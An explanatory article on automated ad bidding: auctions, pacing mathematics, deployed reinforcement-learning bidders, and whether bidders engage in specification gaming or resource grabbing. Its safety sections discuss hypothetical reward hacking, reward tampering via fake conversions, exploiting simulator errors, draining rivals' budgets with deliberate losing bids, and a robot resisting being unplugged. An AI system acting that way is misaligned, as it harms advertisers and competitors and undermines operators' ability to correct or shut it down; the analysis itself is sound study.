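# Specification Gaming and Resource Grabbing in Automated Advertising Bidders

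## How does automated ad bidding work?

Automated ad bidding, or autobidding, uses software to choose how much an advertiser offers for each chance to show an ad online. The advertiser sets a goal, such as maximizing sales, and limits, usually a budget and a maximum average cost per sale. The software, called an autobidder, uses these instructions to set a separate bid for every auction the ad could enter. Search engines, social networks, shopping sites and other websites sell ad space this way.

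Autobidders spend money to maximise a metric, and they bid in far more auctions than any person could review. This makes them a natural place to look for two problems that AI safety researchers expect from capable optimisers. One is specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal goal while missing its purpose. The other is instrumental behaviour, which here would mean gathering budget or influence because it helps with the goal. Whether a deployed bidder does either depends a good deal on what its designers told it to maximise and on who runs it.

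### From page load to payment

Suppose someone opens an article on a newspaper's website. The newspaper is the publisher, which has ad space to sell. As the page loads, the publisher's ad server finds an empty slot and offers it to an ad exchange. *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025), a memorandum from the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that the ad server manages the sale and display of ads for the website, while the exchange conducts the real-time auction. The exchange sells an impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person.

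The exchange sends a description of the impression (the page, the device, a rough location) to several buying platforms, which advertisers use to run their campaigns. Each platform looks for campaigns that fit, and the autobidder computes a bid for each one. According to Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, a summary of the same court case, an exchange can collect and rank bids from many buying tools almost instantly. The highest bidder's ad appears on the page. The advertiser's payment passes through the buying platform and the exchange to the publisher, and the firms in between deduct their fees.

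After an impression is sold, the autobidder still needs to find out whether the ad worked. If the reader clicks and buys a pair of shoes the next day, tracking code on the shop's website reports a conversion, meaning the action the advertiser was paying for. An attribution rule then assigns the credit to one ad or several. The autobidder has access only to this record, not to the sale itself. Measurement firms do much of the counting, and fraud-detection firms try to establish that a person, not a program, saw the ad. The *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), produced by the American advertising trade body IAB with the accountancy firm PwC, puts AI-driven bots at over half of global web traffic.

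The chain is much shorter on a search engine or a social network, where one company is the publisher, the auctioneer and the buying platform. The roles overlap on the open web too. Google owns AdX, a large exchange, and a widely used publisher ad server. In April 2025, a US federal judge found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and publisher ad servers.

### First-price and second-price auctions

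In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the highest losing bid. If three advertisers, Ann, Ben and Cal, value an impression at 10, 7 and 4 cents and bid those amounts, Ann wins and pays 7 cents.

None of them could have done better with a different bid. If Ann had bid 8 cents, she would still have paid 7, and if she had bid 6, she would have lost an impression worth 3 cents more to her than its price. Ben could have won by bidding 11 cents, but he would have paid 10 cents for an impression worth 7 to him. Economists call an auction truthful when bidders can do no better than to bid what the impression is worth to them.

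In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If Ann bids her full value of 10 cents, she gains nothing by winning. With the highest rival bid at 7 cents, she should bid slightly more than 7, but she doesn't know what the rival bid is. If she bids 9 cents she gives up most of her possible gain, and if she bids 6 she loses the auction. Each bidder therefore has to forecast the others' bids, which is another job for software. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024).

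The argument for honest bidding assumes that Ann wants to maximize the gap between an impression's value and its cost, but most autobidders are instructed to pursue a different goal.

### What the advertiser sets and what the software predicts

In the oldest kind of autobidding, the advertiser supplies a daily budget and some keywords, and the software buys as many clicks as it can. In two newer kinds, the advertiser sets a target based on what happens after the click. A target CPA (cost per acquisition, or per action) sets an average cost per conversion. A target ROAS (return on ad spend) sets an average return, so a £100 sale counts for more than a £10 one.

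Google's *About Target CPA bidding* gives the example of an advertiser who sets a target of $10 per conversion. The system then tries to get as many conversions as possible within the budget at an average cost of $10. The target is an average, not a ceiling, so one conversion may cost $14 if another costs $6. The actual average can also differ from the target. Google warns that it depends on competition in the auctions, changes to the advertiser's website, and whether people convert as often as the system predicted.

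The advertiser also chooses which recorded actions count as conversions, and Google's bidding optimises only for those actions. If a shop includes newsletter sign-ups, the bidder will spend money to get them.

Advertisers have mostly lost direct control over bids. Google advises against setting a maximum bid under target CPA because a cap can stop the system from meeting the target. Even the adjustment for mobile phones now changes the target. A 40% increase turns a $10 target into a $14 target on phones, and the software still works out the bid.

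To do so, it has to estimate the chance that a particular person will click or convert. The signals Google lists include device, browser, location, time of day and membership of a remarketing list (people who have already dealt with the advertiser). With a $10 target, a click with a 2% chance of leading to a sale is worth 20 cents, and a click with a 5% chance is worth 50 cents. The autobidder then scales these values up or down by a single number, the bid multiplier, to keep the average on target and make the budget last.

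### The bidder's problem in symbols

Aggarwal and colleagues write the task as a constrained optimisation. In slightly simplified notation, the bidder faces a series of auctions, and for each auction *j*:

- *vⱼ* is the predicted value of winning
- *xⱼ* is 1 if the bidder wins and 0 if it loses
- *pⱼ* is the payment, which is zero after a loss

With a budget *B* and a minimum return *τ* (tau) on each dollar spent, the problem is:

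maximise Σ *xⱼvⱼ*

subject to Σ *pⱼ* ≤ *B*

and Σ *xⱼvⱼ* ≥ *τ* Σ *pⱼ*

The second constraint covers both kinds of target. For a target CPA, *vⱼ* is the chance of a conversion and *τ* is one divided by the target, so a $10 target means at least 0.1 conversions per dollar spent. For a target ROAS, *vⱼ* is the expected sales value, and *τ* = 4 means at least $4 of sales per dollar spent.

A bidder built to solve this problem is a value maximiser. Payments appear in its constraints but not in its objective, so saving a dollar improves its result only if that dollar buys something else. A profit maximiser, the standard agent in economics textbooks, instead maximises Σ (*xⱼvⱼ* − *pⱼ*), with value expressed in money.

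Value maximisers and profit maximisers can earn an advertiser very different profits. For example, a shop might earn $12 on each sale before advertising costs, and be able to buy 100 sales through ads at $5 each and another 50 at $20 each. All 150 would cost $1,500, an average of $10 a sale. A value maximiser with a target of $10 a sale and enough budget would buy all 150, leaving the shop with a profit of $300. A profit maximiser would stop at 100, leaving it with $700. The value maximiser is working as specified, because its objective doesn't include profit.

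Advertisers still give such instructions because a target is easier to write down than the monetary value of each click or sale, which a profit maximiser needs to know. Aggarwal and colleagues note that many advertisers find this value hard to state. Because it works from a target instead, a value maximiser will usually spend until it reaches one of its limits, stopping earlier only when more money would win nothing more.

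In a truthful auction, the best strategy for this problem is to bid a constant multiple of each impression's predicted value, which is why so much of the engineering concerns that multiplier. In a first-price auction, the best bid is a more complicated function of value.

### Who owns which part

Automated ad bidding involves several layers of optimisers, which can have different goals and often belong to different companies.

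| Layer | What it sets | Owner on the open web | Owner on a search engine, social network or shopping site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign manager (a person) | Budget, target, which conversions count | Advertiser or its agency | Advertiser or its agency |
| Prediction model | Estimated chance of a click or conversion | Usually the buying platform | The platform |
| Pacing controller | Bid multiplier | Buying platform or a specialist bidding firm | Usually the platform |
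| Auction settings | Auction format, minimum price, which ads are eligible | Exchange and publisher | The platform |

Pacing means adjusting bids, or sitting out some auctions, so that a budget lasts for its intended period. Each layer treats the others as part of its environment. If the prediction model starts to overestimate conversions by a fifth, bids rise by a fifth and stay too high until the growing cost per conversion leads the controller to lower the multiplier. If the exchange sets a minimum price of 8 cents, Ann pays 8 cents for her impression instead of 7, though no bidder has changed anything. If the campaign manager sees that the week's sales cost too much and tightens the target, the controller has a new goal to meet. A bad outcome may therefore originate in any of the layers.

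The last column of the table also shows a conflict of interest, since the company that collects the money runs the software that decides how much to bid. Advertisers can use third-party bidding software in some markets, but the platform's own tool is often the obvious choice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes Meta's bidder as an agent that the platform owns and that spends the advertiser's money.

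### How much advertising is automated

US internet advertising brought in $294.6 billion in 2025, according to IAB. Programmatic advertising, which IAB describes as automated buying, accounted for $162.4 billion of that, or about 55%. It grew by 20.5% in a year, compared with 13.9% for all internet advertising.

Meta's Advantage+ tools hand the choice of audience, placement and budget to one automated system, according to the trade site PPC Land. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that Advantage+ was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's advertising revenue for the 2026 quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year at that rate, so Advantage+ now handles nearly a third of it.

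Neither figure directly measures spending through autobidders. The programmatic figure can include ads for which a person chose the bid. The Advantage+ figure is probably too low, because Meta advertisers can use automated bids without automating the rest of the campaign. Together, these figures suggest that more than half of American online advertising is now bought automatically, and that software also sets the bid for a large share, though the exact share is unknown.

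### Control loops and reinforcement learning

Early online advertisers set fixed bids by hand. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) describes how platforms then added throttling, which slows an ad's delivery so that the budget does not run out by mid-morning, and later moved to software that adjusts the bids. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for comparing such software, sorts today's autobidders into classical control, reinforcement learning and generative models. Questions about what a bidder has learned do not apply to classical controllers, which do not learn.

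The usual classical design is the PID controller, a feedback formula also used in thermostats and cruise control. It compares a measurement with a target and corrects the bid based on the current gap (proportional), the gap's accumulated total over time (integral) and how fast the gap is changing (derivative). If a campaign has spent 60% of its daily budget when the plan called for 50%, the controller lowers the bids. Engineers choose the target and the strength of each correction.

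*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) calls PID controllers the backbone of industrial pacing and names LinkedIn, Yahoo and Alibaba among their users. *HMAF* (2026) proposes replacing a standard PID system at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services platform, with one that still uses a PID controller for small corrections.

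Reinforcement learning replaces some of the engineers' choices with a policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which the software adjusts to earn a higher numerical reward. At Pinterest, a PID controller still sets the bids, but once a day a learned model picks the controller's settings for each campaign. The model can raise or lower each of two coefficients by a fixed percentage or leave it unchanged, so it has nine possible actions. Zhou and colleagues limited the model's role because a neural network that sets bids directly can overspend or underspend badly, and engineers may struggle to find out why. In a live test, adding the model cut the cost per click by 0.25% without reducing revenue.

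The learned model in Pinterest's system maximises a single day's result and gives no weight to later days. The system as a whole favours cheap clicks early in a campaign and full spending near the end, but that pattern comes from a weighting the engineers wrote by hand. Someone who saw only the bids might well mistake it for a learned instrumental strategy.

Meta's bidder is designed for a longer time horizon. The version Rawat describes, published by Korenkevych and colleagues in 2023, sets live bids using a fixed formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers. Meta tuned those numbers offline with reinforcement learning, using records of about 200,000 week-long campaigns in which it had added small random changes to the bids. In training, a reward one day away counted about three quarters as much as an immediate one. Meta then discarded the neural networks used in training and deployed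 only the tuned formula, which improved the company's performance measure by 0.17% in one live test and 0.16% in another.

Chinese shopping platforms have given learned policies more control over bidding. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba tested a bidder that chose one of a hundred settings each hour, based on the remaining budget, the time and recent results. Its reward was the value of the purchases it won over the day, so holding money back for a better hour could increase its reward. *PRO-Bid* (2026) reports a trial on an unnamed large e-commerce platform where the production system already used reinforcement learning. On Alibaba's Taobao, *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) added reinforcement learning to a generative bidder, a model that plans a campaign by producing a likely sequence of steps. Sales value was 3% higher than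 with the earlier generative system.

The clearest recent case of a learned policy in full use comes from JD.com, another Chinese retailer. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *TUGB*, describe a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that sets bids across the company's search advertising. It first learned to imitate bids from past campaigns. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated market, with a reward for a target-CPA campaign of this form:

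reward = min((target CPA / actual CPA)^β, 1) × conversions won

The exponent β sets how steeply a campaign's score falls when it exceeds its target. If β were 2, a campaign that ran 25% over its target would keep 64% of its score. Extra conversions can outweigh this penalty, and coming in under the target earns no bonus, so the system is a value maximiser with a soft limit. In live use it raised advertisers' spending by 2.32%, which JD.com counts as a success.

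A bidding policy trained in a simulated market can score well by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, with bids that would do badly in a real auction. To guard against this in their own training method, Yuan and colleagues built several versions of the simulator and subtracted points from the policy's score wherever the versions disagreed.

There is much less outside evidence for Google. Its help page describes the inputs and the target but does not name the algorithm that connects them.

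## What would count as gaming or resource grabbing by a bidder?

An autobidder that delivers many recorded conversions at the target cost has followed its instructions, but the advertiser may still have gained very little. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, in which a system meets its literal objective but misses the intended outcome. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

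Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on the reward, since the learning algorithm had done its job. They warn that better algorithms make the problem harder, because a slight mistake in the reward may do no harm until an algorithm is strong enough to find the intricate solution that exploits it. They also include reward tampering, which means altering whatever measures or stores the objective. A bidder would be gaming its objective if it bought clicks from people who were going to buy anyway, and tampering if it triggered the shop's tracking code without a sale.

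### Hackable proxies

Recorded conversions are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the advertiser wants. Usually the advertiser wants added sales, meaning sales that would not have happened without the ads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the danger. Write *J* for the total reward that a policy earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

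*J*(π′) > *J*(π) when *J* counts the proxy, and

*J*(π′) < *J*(π) when *J* counts the true reward.

For example, a bidder might earn one point of reward for each recorded conversion. Under policy π, it bids mostly for people who have never visited the shop and records 80 conversions, 50 of which the ads caused. Under π′, it bids mostly for people who have left shoes in an online basket and records 120 conversions, 20 of which the ads caused. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward by half but cuts the sales caused by the ads from 50 to 20, so the proxy is hackable.

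Very few proxies are safe under this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can follow any policy, including those that choose at random, a proxy that distinguishes between policies is safe only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does. For example, suppose the best possible policy records 100 conversions a day and causes 100 sales, staying out of every auction produces neither, and a third policy records 60 conversions and causes 40 sales. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between the best policy and staying out would average 50 of each. Switching from the coin toss to the third policy would raise recorded conversions from 50 to 60 but cut the sales caused from 50 to 40. If engineers restrict the software to a finite list of policies, some imperfect proxies are safe, but recorded conversions may not be one of them.

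A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking, because the software might never find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) agrees, and argues that a definition should start from proxies that someone might reasonably choose. Maximising the exact opposite of the true reward, for example, would give terrible results, but nobody would choose it as a proxy. A newer definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, therefore requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. An advertiser could use its old manual bids as the reference policy and run an experiment to find out whether its proxy is hackable.

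### The argument for instrumental convergence

Resource grabbing is a different worry, because a system might do it in pursuit of a perfectly specified goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The system chooses actions according to how well they serve a goal.
2. The goal depends on what happens later as well as on the next moment.
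3. Some things, such as money, energy and staying switched on, help with almost any goal of this kind.
4. The system can get or keep those things for less than they are worth to the goal, and it can work out how.
5. It will therefore tend to do so, whatever its final goal is.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot. It can't win games while it is off, so stopping people from unplugging it serves its goal. More energy and computing time would also help it win, and its goal doesn't account for harm to whoever had those resources before.

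*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned this into a general thesis with conditions. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive if its goal extends into the future. Whether it has a reason to gather resources depends on what it must give up to get them. An agent with no easy way to get more, or with competitors of similar power, may do better to use what it has. A modest goal alone does not remove the incentive. In Bostrom's example, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use any amount of extra resources to recheck the count if checking had no downside for it.

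Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They model the world as a set of states with moves between them, and a reward function gives each state a score. The power of a state *s* is the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

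Here *V*(*s*) is the best total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the part it gets for being in *s*. The discount rate γ (gamma) sets how much a reward one step away counts compared with an immediate one. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues' main results rest on a counting argument. In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork where one road leads to a dead end and the other leads to a junction with three dead ends. If the four dead ends are given different rewards at random, the largest reward lies beyond the junction in three cases out of four, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up will usually head for the junction. Being shut down resembles the single dead end. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, keeping more options open is optimal for most ways of shuffling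 the rewards. The tendency depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the next state matters, and neither road has an advantage when rewards are assigned at random.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* does not prove that agents take resources from others, but conjectures that they do when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Its theorems concern optimal policies, and it cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal. A later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), aims to extend the theory to learned policies.

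### How much do the theorems establish?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt demands too much and will probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

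Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. In a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. Over a series of decisions, it is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. The bias towards later choices can even favour playing Russian roulette, if surviving a round brings another choice and the safe option ends the game. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

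In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful and asks how far an agent would go to get it. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. That claim is much stronger than any about a bidder, but two of the objections to it apply at any scale. One is to theorems that predict power-seeking by counting states. Suppose engineers replaced the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states that an agent could enter but never leave. The counting argument would then predict that most agents would enter it, which would make the danger easy to fix. A sophisticated agent might instead see that all those states amount to being off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

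The other objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so shuffled versions of them reveal little about what it will do. Someone who helps an old lady across the street might rob her if the values of the two acts were swapped, but that doesn't mean they came close to robbing her. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that designers try to specify good rewards but replying that rewards which avoid harmful power-seeking may still be hard to specify. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the thesis but perhaps little predictive value unless something is known about the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which no ad bidder has.

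### What could power mean for a bidder?

A bidder can only name a price. It can't copy itself, rent more computers or stop a campaign manager from pausing the campaign. The advertiser sets the bidder's budget, and a typical training episode ends at midnight or with the campaign, after which unspent money adds nothing to the reward. Bostrom's conditions under which an agent has little reason to gather resources fit this situation well, since the bidder has no direct way to get more money and usually competes against similar software.

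Under Turner and colleagues' definition, a bidder's unspent budget gives it power. A bidder with $100 left at 6 p.m. can make any bid it could make with $60, and can keep bidding for longer. Saving money for later would then count as seeking power, so the definition seems far too easy to satisfy. There is also little need to reason about most possible rewards, because a bidder's engineers wrote its reward down and can use it, along with the day's prices, to work out whether saving would increase the reward.

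A bid could also affect a bidder's later budget and prices. If a campaign reports cheap conversions, the advertiser may give it a bigger budget later. If an exchange sets its minimum prices from past bids, bidding lower now could make later impressions cheaper.

A bidder could also drain its rivals' budgets. Suppose Ben bids 7 cents in a second-price auction and would normally pay 4. Another bidder that doesn't want the impression could bid 6, lose on purpose and make Ben pay 6. If this happened all afternoon, Ben's budget would buy a third fewer impressions and might run out before the evening, leaving the other bidder with less competition then.

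A learning system will find such a strategy only if its reward includes the later gain and its training includes the effect that produces it. Pinterest's model gives no weight to later days, so it isn't rewarded for accepting a lower score today to get a larger budget tomorrow. A bidder can't learn to exhaust its rivals' budgets in a simulated market where those budgets never run out.

### Five tests

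These definitions and premises suggest five questions to ask about any suspicious bidding pattern.

1. Was the behaviour learned or programmed? The instrumental argument concerns strategies that a system finds while pursuing a goal. If engineers wrote a spending schedule into the code, the schedule is evidence about the engineers. Answering this usually requires the code, the reward and some account of the training, not just the bids.

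2. Does it raise the proxy against the advertiser's purpose? This is the test for specification gaming. It requires a measure of the true goal, such as an experiment that withholds ads from some people at random, and a reference policy for comparison.

3. Is a resource kept or gained beyond the allotment? *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) separates the drive to acquire resources, including by taking them from others, from the drive to use them efficiently. A bidder that moves its own money from morning to evening is being efficient. If it ends up with tomorrow's money or another campaign's share, it has acquired something.

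4. Does the system act on rivals or rules, or only respond to prices? Every bid can affect a price, so a side effect is not enough. The question is whether the bidder gives up something now because of how its bid will change other bidders' budgets or the auction's settings.

5. Does the behaviour vanish when the horizon or reward changes? A strategy that is only a means to an end should disappear when it no longer serves that end. A real test involves retraining, because a policy that has finished learning will carry on as before even if someone changes the reward.

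A behaviour is specification gaming if it raises the proxy while undermining the advertiser's purpose, even if it gathers no resources. Learned resource grabbing is harder to establish. Training must have produced the behaviour, the bidder must go beyond its allotment or act on rivals or rules, and the behaviour must stop when it no longer raises the proxy.

### A bidder that saves half its budget

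Suppose a shop gives its bidder $200 a day, and the bidder still has $100 left at 6 p.m. Clicks cost 50 cents all day. About 2% of daytime clicks lead to a recorded conversion, compared with 4% of evening clicks, but only $100 worth of clicks is available in the evening. Spending $100 in each period produces about 4 conversions during the day and 8 in the evening, for a total of 12. Spending all $200 during the day would produce about 8.

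If an engineer programmed a PID controller to keep half the budget until 6 p.m., we wouldn't need the instrumental argument to explain the saving. Suppose instead that the bidder learned to save through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each conversion recorded before midnight and no spending schedule.

The shop then runs an experiment and finds that its ads caused half of the recorded conversions, both by day and in the evening. Saving has therefore raised added sales from 4 to 6, which serves the shop's purpose as well as the proxy. If most evening customers had been about to buy anyway, the ads might have caused half of the daytime conversions but only one in eight of the evening ones. The same bids would then be specification gaming, because saving would raise recorded conversions from 8 to 12 while cutting added sales from 4 to 3.

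In either version, the bidder draws on the day's allotment and spends it by midnight. It waits because evening clicks are better value, without trying to change what anyone else does. If the engineers retrained it with a reward that stopped at 6 p.m., it should learn to spend everything by then. The saving is therefore weakly instrumental, as a means to later conversions, but it is ordinary budgeting rather than resource grabbing.

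Suppose the bidder had trained against rivals with limited budgets and had learned to use up Ben's money by placing losing bids in the afternoon. It would still have $100 at 6 p.m., and its spending chart could look the same. But it would be weakening a rival to get cheaper impressions later, and if retraining with a 6 p.m. cutoff ended the losing bids, they would count as learned resource grabbing.

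## Do pacing algorithms hoard budget?

Pacing algorithms hold money back on most days because they are designed to make a budget last. Hoarding would mean holding back money that could still have bought something the advertiser wanted. Distinguishing hoarding from ordinary pacing requires knowing the best possible way to spend the budget, which can be calculated exactly for a small campaign.

### Four impressions and ten cents

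Suppose a bidder has 10 cents to spend, and four impressions arrive one after another in second-price auctions.

| Impression | Predicted value (points) | Price (cents) | Value per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 9 | 3 | 3 |

A bidder that buys whatever it can afford buys the first two for 7 cents. It then has 3 cents left, which is too little for the third, so it buys the fourth and finishes with a total value of 19.

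A paced bidder might instead offer 0.6 cents per point of value. Its bids are 2.4, 3.6, 6 and 5.4 cents, so it loses the first auction and wins the other three. It spends exactly 10 cents and finishes with 25 points.

Saving the first 4 cents was useful because they bought something better later, but a value maximiser gains nothing from money left at the end. A bidder that offered only 0.35 cents per point would win just the fourth impression and finish with 9 points and 7 unspent cents, the worst result of the three.

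### The shadow price of money

The multiplier of 0.6 is a solution to a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Let *pⱼ* now stand for the price of winning auction *j*. With only a budget to respect, a value maximiser's problem is:

maximise Σ *xⱼvⱼ*

subject to Σ *xⱼpⱼ* ≤ *B* and 0 ≤ *xⱼ* ≤ 1

This version lets the bidder buy part of an impression, which makes little difference over thousands of auctions. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, which approaches the best result from above:

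minimise *αB* + Σ *δⱼ*

subject to *δⱼ* ≥ *vⱼ* − *αpⱼ*, *δⱼ* ≥ 0 and *α* ≥ 0

Here *α* (alpha) is the shadow price of money, meaning the extra value that one more cent of budget would bring. At the optimum, *δⱼ* (delta) is whatever value impression *j* has left after a charge of *α* for each cent it costs, or zero if nothing is left. Any permitted choice of *α* and *δⱼ* puts a ceiling on the value the budget can win, because

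Σ *xⱼvⱼ* ≤ Σ *xⱼ*(*αpⱼ* + *δⱼ*) ≤ *αB* + Σ *δⱼ*

The first inequality follows from the dual's constraint, and the second follows from the budget and the limit of one purchase per impression. The best plan's value equals the lowest ceiling, so both inequalities must be equalities. The bidder must therefore win every impression with *vⱼ* > *αpⱼ* and none with *vⱼ* < *αpⱼ*, and it must spend the whole budget unless *α* = 0.

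In a second-price auction, the bidder can carry out this plan without knowing any price in advance. It bids

*bⱼ* = *vⱼ* / *α*

and wins whenever the price is lower than that. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that this kind of formula gives the optimal result in any truthful auction, provided that *α* is right.

In the example, a multiplier of 0.6 means that *α* is 5/3. The ceiling is 25, made up of 16⅔ for the budget and 0, 1, 3⅓ and 4 for the four impressions, so no other way of spending the 10 cents could beat the paced bidder. Any *α* between 1 and 2 gives the same ceiling, because an eleventh cent would add 1 point by buying a quarter of the first impression, while one cent less would lose 2 points by giving up a third of the second.

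The last condition on the best plan shows formally why a value maximiser does not hoard. If it has money left over, *α* must be 0, so its bids have no upper limit and it has already won everything on offer. (If it can buy only whole impressions, it may also have a few cents left that are too little for another one.) A profit maximiser bids *vⱼ* / (1 + *α*). When *α* = 0, it bids each impression's full value and may leave money unspent, because money it keeps counts towards profit.

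### Adding a target for returns

A minimum return *τ* brings in a second shadow price, *λ* (lambda), which measures how much value the target costs the campaign. Impression *j* then contributes

*vⱼ* + *λ*(*vⱼ* − *τpⱼ*) − *αpⱼ*

The middle term rewards impressions that beat the target and penalises those that miss it. The whole expression is positive when the price is below

*bⱼ* = *vⱼ* × (1 + *λ*) / (*α* + *λτ*)

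so this becomes the bid. Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*, derive the same formula for the case *τ* = 1. (ROS stands for return on spend.)

With a $10 target (*τ* = 0.1), an ample budget (*α* = 0) and a *λ* of 2, the bidder will pay up to $15 for a conversion. If the budget becomes tight and *α* rises to 0.1, that maximum falls to $10.

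A return target also gives the bidder a legitimate reason to leave money unspent. If a shop sets a target of $5 in ad spending per sale, but nearly every sale costs $20, the bidder won't spend most of the budget. From the spending chart alone, this could look like hoarding, but the bidder is following the shop's target.

Platforms don't always compute the two shadow prices together. Budget pacing came first, and Balseiro and colleagues explain that separate business units, or separate companies, often run the software for budgets and the software for returns. They compared three ways of combining them:

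- One system tracks both shadow prices and uses the formula above.
- Two systems each work out a multiplier, and the bidder uses the lower one.
- The return system sets a bid, and the budget system then reduces it.

The first two miss the return target by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, so the average error per auction approaches zero. In the third, either the error or the lost value can grow in proportion to the number of auctions. The two feedback loops can become unstable, probably because each one reacts to results that the other has already changed. Someone watching such a campaign might mistake this poor coordination between two simple controllers for a strange motive in the bidder.

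### How the bidder corrects itself

The right *α* depends on impressions that haven't arrived yet, so the bidder must start with a guess and correct it. *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets* (Celli, Colini-Baldeschi et al., 2022) notes that this can fail in two ways, with the bidder either running out of budget too early and missing good opportunities later, or ending the campaign with money unspent.

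Balseiro and Gur analysed a simple correction in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (2019). With a budget *B* for *m* auctions, the bidder aims to spend *B*/*m* per auction on average. After each auction it sets

new *α* = old *α* + *η* × (payment − *B*/*m*)

and replaces any negative result with zero. The step size *η* (eta) controls how quickly it reacts. Overspending raises the shadow price, which lowers the next bid.

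Aggarwal and colleagues print this update with the sign reversed, as *B*/*m* minus the payment. This must be a slip, because they describe the rule as gradient descent, which steps against the slope, and *B*/*m* minus the payment is the slope. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) restates Balseiro and Gur's algorithm with the sign shown here.

With the misprinted sign, overspending would lead to more overspending. A profit maximiser with *α* = 0.5, a step size of 0.1 and a spending rate of 2.5 cents per auction bids 6.7 cents for an impression worth 10. If it has just paid 4 cents, the correct rule raises *α* to 0.65 and lowers its next bid for an impression of the same value to 6.1 cents. The misprinted rule would lower *α* to 0.35 and raise that bid to 7.4 cents. A bidder that kept losing under the misprinted rule would bid less after every loss and could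 end the day with most of its budget unspent, which would look very much like hoarding from outside.

With the correct sign, there is a guaranteed limit on how early the algorithm can run out of money. Gaitonde and colleagues restate this bound, which holds for any sequence of values and rival bids. For example, suppose there are a million auctions, no impression is worth more than 1 cent, and the budget allows half a cent per auction. With a step size of 0.001 and *α* capped at 1, the money cannot run out more than about 2,000 auctions before the end, or 0.2% of the campaign.

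If values and prices keep coming from the same distribution, the total loss compared with the best plan in hindsight also grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions. A hundred times as many auctions would bring at most about ten times the loss.

No such guarantee is possible when traffic can change arbitrarily. Gaitonde and colleagues describe the spend-or-save dilemma, in which an algorithm can't know whether to spend now or wait for something better. A bidder that saves $100 for an evening rush that never comes has made a bad forecast. Its advertiser loses the same opportunities as if the bidder had hoarded the money, but the bidder needs a better forecast rather than a new objective.

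### Formulas and practice

*Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) notes that researchers often study multipliers in first-price auctions too, although a simple multiplier is not the best strategy there. Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues suggest that bidders with a good model of their competition instead scale the impression's value by the multiplier, then calculate the best single-auction bid for an impression worth that much.

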